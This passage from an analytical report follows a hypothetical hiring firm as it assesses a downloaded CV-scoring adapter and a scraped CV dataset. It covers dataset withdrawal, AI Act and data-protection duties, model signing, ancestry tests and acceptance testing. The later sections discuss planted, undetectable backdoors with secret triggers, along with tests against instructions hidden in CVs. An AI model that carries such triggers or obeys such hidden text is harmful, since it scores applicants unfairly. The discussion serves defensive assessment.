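The best evidence on what happens after a dataset is withdrawn is several years old and concerns face datasets. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million web photographs, and DukeMTMC contained camera footage of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both in April 2019, after an outside investigation raised ethical concerns. Peng and colleagues later studied 946 papers that cited these datasets, a third face dataset, or something derived from one of them. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times.

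MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archive sites, and 20 projects on GitHub still offered models trained on it. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of the 21 projects that had published such models passed this restriction on to their users. The licence had disappeared along with the dataset's website, so new users could not easily check what it allowed. DukeMTMC remained available mainly through two derived datasets that contained its images.

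The creators also didn't clearly tell anyone to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and Runway later gave a similar explanation for Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but not through any official channel. The counts cover only published research, so they don't show how many companies continued to use the data.

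LAION-5B is a stronger test of withdrawal because its publisher did most of what a responsible supplier would do. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. LAION says it heard about the report from the press one day before publication. It withdrew the dataset and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Child protection organisations then supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION compared these with the hashes it already had, which let it find matches without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and published the cleaned list as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

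People with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete any links that the new list lacks. Tens of millions of links were removed, nearly all of them legal, so the comparison does not reveal which ones are illegal. But the hashes cover only material that the organisations knew about by July 2024, and LAION cannot make anybody compare the lists.

Cleaning the list also does not change models already trained on it. ABC News reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, commended the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway removed one such model the same week, but users soon pointed each other to a copy.

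The scholars Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, cited by Peng and colleagues, warn that if withdrawn training data disappears completely, nobody can study what systems in daily use have learned from it. A closed archive for approved researchers would meet this concern for most datasets, though not for illegal images.

### What the AI Act says about data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers all data, including free data, that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. It will apply to hiring systems from December 2027. The provider's practices must deal with how the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, identify gaps in the data and decide how to address those gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete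 and free of errors.

As it did under ISO/IEC 42001, the hiring firm could record that it failed to trace the data and explain how it made up for the gap. That is a partly convincing answer to the rule on origin. The rule on representative data is harder to satisfy, because it concerns the data itself. The firm can compare the occupations in the file with those of the people who apply to its customers, but it cannot tell who was left out before publication. Not knowing the data's origin is probably not a breach by itself, but it makes other breaches hard to rule out.

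Like control A.7.4 of the ISO standard, Article 10 makes more sense if it applies only to the data the firm itself handles. An authority can judge the downloaded weights under the Act's rules on accuracy and robustness.

The firm can learn a little about the base model's data from the training summary that Article 53(1)(d) requires even of open-source providers. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data used for a given type of content, and list the websites they scraped most. They can describe smaller datasets in general terms.

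If a publisher used public datasets totalling 1 trillion tokens of text, it would have to name only those with more than 30 billion tokens. The hiring firm's tuning data, at about 10 million tokens, is 3,000 times smaller than that threshold. A summary may therefore show that a model was trained on a famous withdrawn dataset, but a job applicant can't learn from the summary whether her CV was in the training data.

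### Personal data inside a downloaded model

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions scraped from the web. In a random 0.1% of it, the researchers confirmed 168 CVs and similar documents belonging to people they could also find online. They estimate that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Someone who puts a CV online for recruiters has not agreed to its use in training an AI model, and the dataset's licence cannot substitute for their consent.

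Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, although it consists of numbers. The chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it through ordinary queries, even by accident. Both tests take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

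If the model retains no personal data, unlawful training does not affect its later use, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The hiring firm would still need a legal basis for processing the applications that its customers receive. If the model does retain personal data, any organisation that uses it must appropriately assess whether the developer processed that data unlawfully. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models* says this assessment should cover the source of the data and whether anyone has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when the risk to people is greater. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) adds that the organisation cannot blindly rely on the developer's declaration of conformity with the AI Act.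 Article 2(7) of that Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves data protection law in place.

The hiring firm can read the training summary for its base model and search for decisions against the model's well-known publisher, but it can do neither for the adapter. The absence of a decision against the adapter's maker means little, since an authority is unlikely to have investigated an account that nobody can identify. The firm could try to make the adapter reproduce personal details. If it reproduced none, that would be useful evidence that the adapter is anonymous, but not proof.

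Users should have some duty to investigate how a model was trained, though this may seem unfair when thousands of them use one model that none of them trained. Without that duty, a company could let a stranger train a model on data that the company itself could not lawfully use, and then download the result. The opinion's sliding scale is a reasonable compromise, and a system that scores job applicants belongs near the demanding end. Where training broke the law, authorities can impose fines or order the dataset erased or the model retrained, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

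### Stewards, notices, registries and expiry dates

Researchers have proposed several ways to look after datasets once they are public. Peng and colleagues want creators to act as stewards, monitoring how people use a dataset and updating its licence, documentation and access rules, with conferences and users sharing the work. Creators told the researchers that making datasets already earns little credit, and that a duty to maintain them would make it even less attractive.

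The larger difficulty is that stewards leave. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes how download links break and nobody corrects errors after students graduate and grants end. Because no lasting institution takes over, researchers concentrate on a few well-funded datasets, which may not be the most relevant. Naming a steward is worthwhile, but an integrator should also ask who pays that steward and for how long.

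A deprecation notice tells users to stop using a dataset, and posting one takes much less work than stewardship. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed German text, promises a notice on every site that hosts the collection if it becomes obsolete. There is no central list of users, so only people who return to one of those sites will see the notice. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that publishing on several platforms makes it harder to keep versions consistent, and presumably it is also harder to keep warnings consistent.

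*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. It suggests that creators file a report explaining why they withdrew the data and what users should do next, and that the host keep this report on a permanent page where the data used to be. Papers with Code did something similar for Tiny Images, a withdrawn image dataset, by stating on its page that it had been retracted and should not be used. But Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, so keeping such warnings available also depends on the host staying online.

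A central registry would let a firm check all its datasets against one list of withdrawals. Researchers proposed one in 2022, as *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) notes. The registry would have to recognise a dataset under another name, or after somebody cropped it or merged it with others. Hashes would catch exact copies but miss most derivatives. Peng and colleagues reviewed the management of 38 datasets and found that none had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 citations, they could not tell which dataset the paper meant. *Deprecating Benchmarks* argues that test sets are easier to retire than datasets in general, because developers can run an existing model on a new test straight away. To replace training data, they have to retrain the model.

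An expiry date still works after the publisher has gone. The history of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the third dataset that Peng and colleagues studied, supports using one. Its creators released it for research in 2007, when face recognition was too poor for commercial use. Commercial systems produced 41 of the 49 results added to its website after 2016, but the warning against using the dataset to judge commercial products dates only from 2019. A review every five years might have produced that warning sooner.

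A fixed expiry date would needlessly retire sound datasets, and nobody would enforce it once the publisher had left. Integrators would do better to set their own review dates. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends questioning a dataset's provenance at each stage of a project, with deprecated data and missing consent in mind. Of the shared remedies, a registry with hashes would probably help integrators most, because they wouldn't each have to monitor hundreds of dataset pages.

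### The hiring firm's CVs

Public CV datasets are scarce. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) lists nine earlier CV datasets, only two of them public. One came from the CV-writing site LiveCareer. It is probably the set used in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), although the first paper gives its size as 24,000 CVs and the second as 2,484. The dataset is labelled CC0, which waives copyright, but the uploader says the CVs are examples from a commercial site and so may have had no copyright to waive. The CVs contain no names, and almost all have a placeholder for the employer. The 2026 paper treats them as realistic stand-ins for applications, which is enough for an experiment that changes only the name on a CV. Results from these CVs would be weak evidence that a commercial product treats real applicants fairly.

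The other public dataset has 230,000 CVs from the job site Djinni, with details such as age, gender and religion. A firm could use these details to look for discrimination, but religion is among the categories subject to the strictest rules in data protection law.

The hiring firm knows even less about its own dataset.

| Question | What the firm can show | Where that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the licence cover the CVs? | A label chosen by an unknown uploader | Permission for the uploader's own rights at most |
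| Where did the CVs come from, and why did somebody collect them? | The download page and a record of its enquiries | A gap that Article 10 requires it to address |
| Do they represent the people it will score? | A comparison with its customers' applicants | A partial answer |
| Has anyone withdrawn the dataset? | Dated checks of the host's page | An answer only if the uploader posts a notice |
| May it process the personal data? | Nothing, unless the CVs are truly anonymous | Probably a breach of data protection law |

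The last row is the most serious. A CV with the name removed is still personal data if a rare combination of jobs, dates and towns identifies the person. The firm would then need a legal basis for keeping the CVs and training on them, and would normally have to tell the people concerned. It would struggle to show that its commercial interest outweighs the rights of people who don't know it has their CVs. The firm should stop using the dataset and delete it unless it can trace the source or establish that the data is anonymous.

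It would then need other data to retrain whatever it tuned on those CVs. *JobHop v2* (2026) is a more accountable source. The Flemish public employment service supplied about 440,000 pseudonymised CVs under a formal research agreement that required the researchers to process them on internal machines. The version for release omits locations and gives dates only to the nearest quarter. But it contains career histories instead of full CVs, so an adapter could not learn to read job applications from it.

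The firm's best source of data is probably its customers. These employers already hold real applications, can inform the applicants and can sign a contract that makes them answerable for the data they supply. Past hiring decisions may reflect discrimination, so the firm would still have to check the labels. It would also have to agree terms with each employer and allow time for applicants to be told and to object, so 31 March is a tight deadline.

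## Finding out where a component came from

The hiring firm has nobody to ask about the origin of its adapter or its CVs. It can instead look for records, such as the publisher's description, a list of parts or a digital signature, and it can examine the weights. These sources differ widely in what they prove.

### What publishers write about their own work

Model cards and datasheets are a publisher's own account of a model or dataset, covering details such as its purpose, origin and limitations. The publisher can usually leave out whatever it likes.

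In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found a licence for 73% of them, datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. The figure for datasets is well above the 7.1% in *Don't Trust the Label*, probably because Erfan and colleagues left out the many rarely downloaded models.

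The tool seems to have missed some text. It found no statement of intended use in any of the models, but *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found an intended-use section in more than half of the 378 model cards its researchers read. Those sections were often empty, as were the ones on training and evaluation data. Of the 55,280 models in that study, 60% had no card.

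Other researchers who read cards by hand disagree about some fields. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), which covers 500 models, about 80% of the cards had no information on the training process and 74% had none on evaluation. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which covers 100 cards, over 90% included evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its results. The choice of models may explain the difference. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 cards, found that popular models have longer cards and that publishers were filling in most sections less often over time.

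Even a complete card doesn't prove that its contents are true, so the hiring firm should test the claims in the adapter's saved card.

### Lists of parts

Bills of materials, such as those the Cyber Resilience Act requires, can record a component's origin in a form that programs can read. Two formats are widely used, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI profile has fields for a model's identifiers, version and licence, its type and test metrics, its training data and settings, and its limitations and safety risks. CycloneDX lists a model as a component and attaches a model card with fields for much the same information.

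*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with its own list of security fields. It found no clear place in either for signatures on a model's files or for evidence of who the publisher is. A bill of materials in either format can therefore name a publisher without giving the reader any reason to believe it. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used filled in the supplier field for 99.99% of models, presumably by copying the account name. It would have done the same for the hiring firm's adapter.

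In 2026, governments published two voluntary lists of the minimum information a bill of materials should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued one for AI in May. Its fields fall into seven groups: the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July, covering all software. Agencies from more than a dozen other countries co-wrote it.

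CISA's list replaces the field "Supplier Name" with "Component Producer" because people had found "supplier" ambiguous, particularly for distributors. Depierre and Wheeler made a similar complaint about the word. Anyone listing a component with no clear producer should state that its provenance is unknown. If any information is missing, they should also say whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

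The hiring firm could fill in the main G7 fields for its adapter as follows, using CISA's rule on unknowns. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author of this list | The hiring firm |
| Model name and identifier | CV-scoring adapter, with its former address on the host |
| Version | Unknown. The publisher gave no version number. We use the saved copy of 3 February. |
| Producer | Unknown provenance. A pseudonymous account, since deleted, published the file. |
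| Hash and method | The file's fingerprint, SHA-256 |
| Properties | LoRA adapter; rank and affected layers read from the file |
| Lineage | Loads on the base model listed separately. Unknown whether the maker trained it on exactly that version. |
| Limitations | Unknown from the publisher. See our test report. |
| Training method | Unknown |
| Training data: name, provenance, sensitivity | Unknown. We have not verified the description on the saved page and assume that the data included personal data. |
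| Licence | Label on the saved page, without a licence text. Unknown whether the publisher had the right to grant it. |

The firm could fill in only the fields it can read from the file or its own records. An employer comparing two hiring products would learn something from so many unknown fields, whereas a list with the account's name under "Producer" would look complete but be less useful. The list is most useful when somebody reports a fault in a component, because a firm with many products can then quickly find the affected ones.

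### Signing a model, step by step

Unlike the hiring firm's own hash, a digital signature can connect a file to a person or organisation. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, has a standard way to sign models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works like this:

1. The publisher's program calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the settings, and puts the hashes in one list.
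2. The program signs the whole list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. Changing or swapping any file then makes the check fail.
3. The publisher distributes the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The user's program recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The user still has to know whose key signed the model. OpenSSF prefers to solve this with Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the publisher logs in with an existing account and the service issues a certificate that connects a key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log keeps the certificate and the signature, so users can check them long after the certificate expires, and a company can notice if someone signs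 a model in its name.

To check a signature, the user has to enter the identity they expect the signer to have. That is easy for a well-known company. If the publisher is pseudonymous, a valid signature shows only that whoever controlled a certain account signed the files. It doesn't show who that person is or whether the model responds to a hidden trigger phrase. Signing also creates no duty to the user, since a publisher can sign a model and still release it "as is".

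If the adapter's maker had signed it, the hiring firm could at least tell whether a new file at the old address came from the same signer or from a stranger who had taken over the name. Nobody can add that signature now that the maker has gone.

Large publishers have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs each upload automatically, using the uploader's Kaggle account. But signatures are useful only if users check them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checks at download are still manual. Programmers have been able to sign code for much longer, yet *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded code changes. Developers who sign tend to be prominent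 or security-conscious, so signatures are probably rarest among the obscure publishers whom users most need to identify.

### Copies that the publisher never signed

Many people run a compressed copy of a model instead of the files its publisher released. The compression, called quantisation, rounds each weight from 16 bits to about four. A third party usually does this, and the publisher's signature does not cover the result. The third party can sign its own copy, but its signature doesn't show that the copy came from the original without tampering.

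An outsider could check a converted copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly under the study's protocol. By comparison, when testers rebuilt the software packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, more than 96% came out identical.

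The zero was almost inevitable because GGUF has no field for the computer set-up used in the conversion. The files can still often be reproduced. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files exactly after supplying two kinds of setting that the model cards had left out. The hiring firm can avoid the problem by checking the publisher's original weights and compressing them itself.

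### Reading ancestry from the weights

Weights contain some evidence of their own origin. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, changes its weights only slightly. An investigator can therefore take weights from the same positions in two models, treat them as two long lists a and b, and calculate their cosine similarity:

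cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 if one model descends from the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that combines this comparison with three others. The tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the roughly 15 gigabytes of a model with 7 billion weights. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

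They tested the tool on models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models they scored, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. The test was small, so a true false alarm rate of nearly 3% is still plausible, as is a true success rate of only 80%. Thakur and Khoury (2026) use a different measure in *Training Leaves Traces*. It ranked every related pair in their benchmarks above every unrelated pair, and correctly sorted ten public models of the Llama 2 type into three relatives and seven non-relatives.

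A similarity score for two models is only informative when compared with the scores of unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until they saw that unrelated pairs score about 0.3 to 0.7.

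These methods can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, because the two share no weights. Someone who copies a model can also rearrange its weights to hide the resemblance. Resemblance alone doesn't show which model came first, a question that *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats separately. Customers who rent a model and never see its weights can compare its behaviour with that of other models instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models give the same outputs more often than unrelated models do. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probability each model assigns to certain texts, since a child model should also assign higher probability to the data its parent was tuned on.

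Knowing a model's parent is useful because fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses, and attacks designed for a parent work better on its descendants than attacks designed for unrelated models. An integrator that downloads a complete model from an unknown account could discover that it descends from a well-known model, then read the well-known model's licence and watch for its publisher's security warnings.

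The hiring firm would learn much less about its adapter. Merging an adapter into a base model produces a model that closely resembles the base, so the test would only confirm which base the firm chose, not who trained the adapter or on what data. The firm might do better to search public sites for another file with the same hash, in case that copy's page gives more information.

### Family trees and lost licence terms

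Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues, whom Bin Adil and Aamir cite, found that more than 60% of the models on the site document no parent. They reconstructed family trees from the models' weights instead, but had difficulty with undocumented merges of several models. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the proportions of each model in some merges, provided they already know which models to consider. In one case, their estimates were within 0.011 of each published proportion. Their public family tree covers 55 of the site's roughly 2.9 million models.

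Licence terms can get lost at each step down such a tree. For example, a publisher might release a model under a licence that forbids its use for surveillance, and a developer might then build it into an application labelled "MIT", a licence with no such restriction. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive terms in this way. Some of those applications may be lawful, because a program that merely fetches a model can have a different licence from the model. But the restriction still applies to the weights, and a user who reads only the application's licence will miss it.

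*Don't Trust the Label* found that many chains also include an item with no declared licence. Studies like these can follow only models with documented origins. Jewitt and colleagues began with 1.9 million models and ended with 6,664 in complete chains, partly because so many list no training data or are not used by any application on GitHub. Licence terms are probably even harder to trace for the excluded models. An integrator should therefore look up the licence of every ancestor it can find, instead of relying on the label of the file it downloads.

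### Which of the supplier's functions records can restore

A supply contract provides six things, and records can restore one of them, identity, and part of another, information. A signature can identify the account that released a file, and an ancestry test can lead to the publisher of an earlier model. Cards and lists of parts can preserve what a publisher chose to disclose, but they can't provide answers to questions that come up later.

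Good records of its components help a firm act quickly on a warning, but nobody has to send one. The records don't provide a warranty, repairs or a remedy.

The hiring firm's adapter is unsigned, and no test could independently identify its parent. The firm can prove it is still using the file it saved on 3 February, but it has no record showing whether the adapter scores people fairly.

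## Accepting a component on the strength of one's own tests

Since no record shows whether the hiring firm's adapter scores people fairly, the firm has to test it. Medical device makers, nuclear plant operators and carmakers have long relied on their own tests to accept some parts whose makers did not follow the industry's rules. These industries also have rules for when a user's own tests are not enough.

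### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2015), is the international standard for software in medical devices. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for generally available software not developed for medical devices, such as an operating system. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out that the term also covers older software without adequate development records, including a manufacturer's own. A manufacturer cannot avoid the standard by classifying all of a device's software as SOUP.

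Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, and uses a free library to run the pump's display. The company records the library's exact version, what the pump needs from it (for example, that a changed dose appears on the screen within half a second), and what the library needs, such as memory and a particular operating system. It then tests both sets of requirements. It doesn't have to test everything the library can do. The Johner Institute says some manufacturers try to test everything a component can do, which is hopeless for something as large as an operating system.

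The company must also evaluate any published list of the library's faults, as Mia-Care's guide to the standard explains. Once the pump is on sale, the company keeps checking customers' complaints, the developers' release notes and public databases for new faults. If it finds a dangerous one, it can update or replace the library, switch off a function, or tell hospitals to stop using the pump.

The manufacturer also has to plan for the library to fail. When it assesses how dangerous a piece of software could be, it must assume that the software will fail, however well it did in tests. The usual protection is outside the software, such as a separate monitoring unit that stops the pump whenever the flow exceeds a safe limit.

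The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in its non-binding guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023). A manufacturer using such software gives up control over the software's development but "still bears the responsibility" for the device. The FDA asks for test results for the exact version, a current list of known defects, and an explanation of whether the device's safety functions are isolated from new components. If a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, the manufacturer should also show that the original developer used sound methods and that someone can maintain the software if the developer stops. If the manufacturer cannot show that the methods were sound, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software may not be suitable for the device. A component from a deleted account would probably be unsuitable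 for such a device unless other safeguards reduced the risk enough.

Neither document was written with downloaded weights in mind. A draft second edition of IEC 62304 covers health software that uses AI, but its scope, as given in BSI's *Medical device software*, excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics", which presumably means behaviour that comes from training rather than programming. Those are the two things the hiring firm most needs to check. The Johner Institute thinks the new edition may not appear until 2029.

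### Commercial-grade dedication

US nuclear plants normally buy safety parts from suppliers that follow a strict quality assurance programme. A plant can also buy an ordinary industrial part and put it through a process called dedication. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.3 Definitions* describes the process, which for an electrical relay might go like this:

1. The plant identifies the relay's critical characteristics. These are the features that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that it will do its safety job, such as how fast it switches and how much heat it withstands.
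2. After delivery, the plant verifies them by inspection, tests or analysis. If necessary, it also surveys the maker's quality controls, watches the relay being made or studies its past performance.
3. The plant designates the relay for safety use. The law then treats it as equivalent to one made under the strict programme.
4. Whoever carried out the dedication must evaluate any departures from the technical requirements, report defects and keep records that an auditor can check.

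The plant, the relay's maker or an outside company can do the work. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that plants typically don't have the original design information. They test what the part does instead.

The fourth step makes dedication more than a test programme because an identifiable party takes over the supplier's duty to report defects, and the regulator can enforce that duty. The definitions don't provide for a warranty or compensation, so dedication replaces only part of a supply contract.

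The rule also excludes any part with a critical characteristic that can be verified only by inspection during design and manufacture. A metal casting, for example, might have flaws that no later test would reveal. Such a part does not qualify as a commercial-grade item, so the plant cannot dedicate it and needs a supplier that works under the strict programme.

### Existing software in cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, includes a procedure for qualifying software components. In January 2024 ISO added a specification, *Road vehicles* (2024), for existing software that was not developed to that standard. Under its final draft, *Road vehicles* (2023), a carmaker classifies the software by the uncertainty of its development, which makes faults more likely, and by its complexity, which makes them harder to find. The class determines whether the usual qualification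 procedure is suitable or the carmaker has to do more.

The carmaker may have to add external safety mechanisms to detect and control the software's failures. It can also set a complexity limit above which it should not use the software at all. *Qualification of Complex Pre-existing Software for Safety-critical Automotive Systems* reports that qualifying the software often takes more effort than rebuilding it.

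The hiring firm's adapter would do badly on both criteria. Its development is unknown, and its complexity is hard to measure. The draft suggests counting lines of code or possible paths through a program, but the program that runs the adapter is short and simple. The adapter's complexity is in its weights, which these counts leave out.

### Dedicating the hiring firm's adapter

No law requires the hiring firm to dedicate its adapter, but the firm can use the same method. US bank regulators similarly expect banks to validate models they did not build. The firm first has to state what the adapter is for, which here is to score each applicant only on how well the CV fits the job.

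The firm should no longer be using its public CV dataset, so it tests with applications that employers have supplied under contract and with CVs written by recruiters. The pass marks below are invented.

| Critical characteristic | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| This is the file the firm tested | Compare its hash with the recorded one at every start | An exact match; otherwise the software stops and recruiters read the CVs |
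| The adapter fits the base model | Load it on the named version and look for missing or unused weights | None found |
| Every application gets a usable score | Score 3,000 applications | A whole number from 0 to 100 every time |
| Layout does not affect the score | Reorder the sections of 500 CVs and score them again | No change of more than 3 points |
| Stronger applicants score higher | Ask two recruiters to choose the stronger of two applicants, 600 times | The scores agree with each recruiter as often as the recruiters agree with each other |
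| Age, sex and origin do not affect the score | Score 3,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a detail such as the name | No pair differs by more than 3 points, and the average gap is below half a point |
| Instructions hidden in a CV do not affect the score | Add text addressed to the software to 500 CVs | No change of more than 3 points |
| The adapter has no secret trigger | No test can settle this | None |

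The firm should fix the pass marks before it runs the tests, or it will be tempted to choose marks that the adapter already meets. The test on age, sex and origin needs both of its pass marks, because if the adapter took two points off every woman's score, no pair would differ by more than three points, but many women would still miss the shortlist. The comparison with recruiters is weaker evidence than it looks, because recruiters may share a prejudice.

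If the adapter passes, a named manager approves it for use in the product. The firm then follows the nuclear rule for anyone who dedicates a part by investigating odd scores, telling employers about faults and keeping the records. The approval covers one version of the adapter on one version of the base model. If either changes, the firm runs all the tests again, as the FDA recommends when a manufacturer changes off-the-shelf software.

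The last row is a problem because, under the nuclear rule, a part is not eligible for dedication if it has a critical characteristic that nobody can verify after delivery.

### What 3,000 clean results prove

Suppose all 3,000 pairs of CVs pass, with no gap of more than three points. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the firm may have been lucky. If the rate is p, the chance that one pair passes is 1 − p, and the chance that 3,000 independent pairs all pass is (1 − p)^3,000. The firm looks for the rate at which this much luck would have a chance of only 5%:

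(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

So the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such pairs would fail. When no trial fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If one pair had failed, the limit would be about 0.16%.

This result is useful, but it is consistent with many failures. If employers use the software on 200,000 applicants a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 200 unfair scores. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the firm would need 3 million clean pairs.

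The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the firm took 30 CVs and tried 100 names on each, it would have 3,000 pairs but would have learned little about how the adapter treats other CVs. The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Clean results on CVs in English for sales jobs don't show how the adapter scores CVs in Polish for nursing jobs.

Random tests are especially poor at finding a secret trigger. If one ordinary CV in 10 million happens to contain the trigger phrase, the chance that any of 3,000 test CVs contains it is about 0.03%. An applicant who has been told the phrase will include it on purpose, so its rarity makes the trigger hard to detect without preventing an attack.

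### Hidden behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect

The firm has the weights, so it could try to find a trigger by examining them rather than relying on tests to reveal one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this cannot work for some models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone can set off with a secret. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate. But the company can sell applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications so that the model always approves them.

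Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of proof that a model can contain a backdoor its examiner cannot feasibly detect. The first applies to any model, if the examiner can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Finding a single input on which the altered model differs from the original would then be as hard as forging a digital signature. The second holds even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. Anyone who could reliably tell the altered model from an honest one could also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

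The proofs do not fully support that conclusion for the hiring firm. Because the firm has the weights, the first proof does not show that a backdoor in its adapter would be undetectable. The second covers networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a language model has dozens of layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deeper networks, with a backdoor that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not detect. But the network's first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and its later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider can manipulate the model more effectively than the person with the secret, which makes that backdoor less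 valuable.

Nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinary language model must be undetectable, but the firm has no method that is sure to find one. A search that found nothing would not show that the adapter is clean, and neither would a signature on the file or a government evaluation of the base model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it:

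- The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly. This is the equivalent of inspecting a casting while it is being made. It costs considerably more than ordinary training, and somebody also has to make sure that the random numbers used in training are honest. It's too late for the adapter, whose maker has finished and gone.
- The user could train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. Backdoors of the digital-signature kind can survive this.
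- The user could add random noise to each input before the model processes it. This works only if the user knows roughly how large a change sets off the backdoor, and too much noise makes the model useless.

### An honest publisher may not know either

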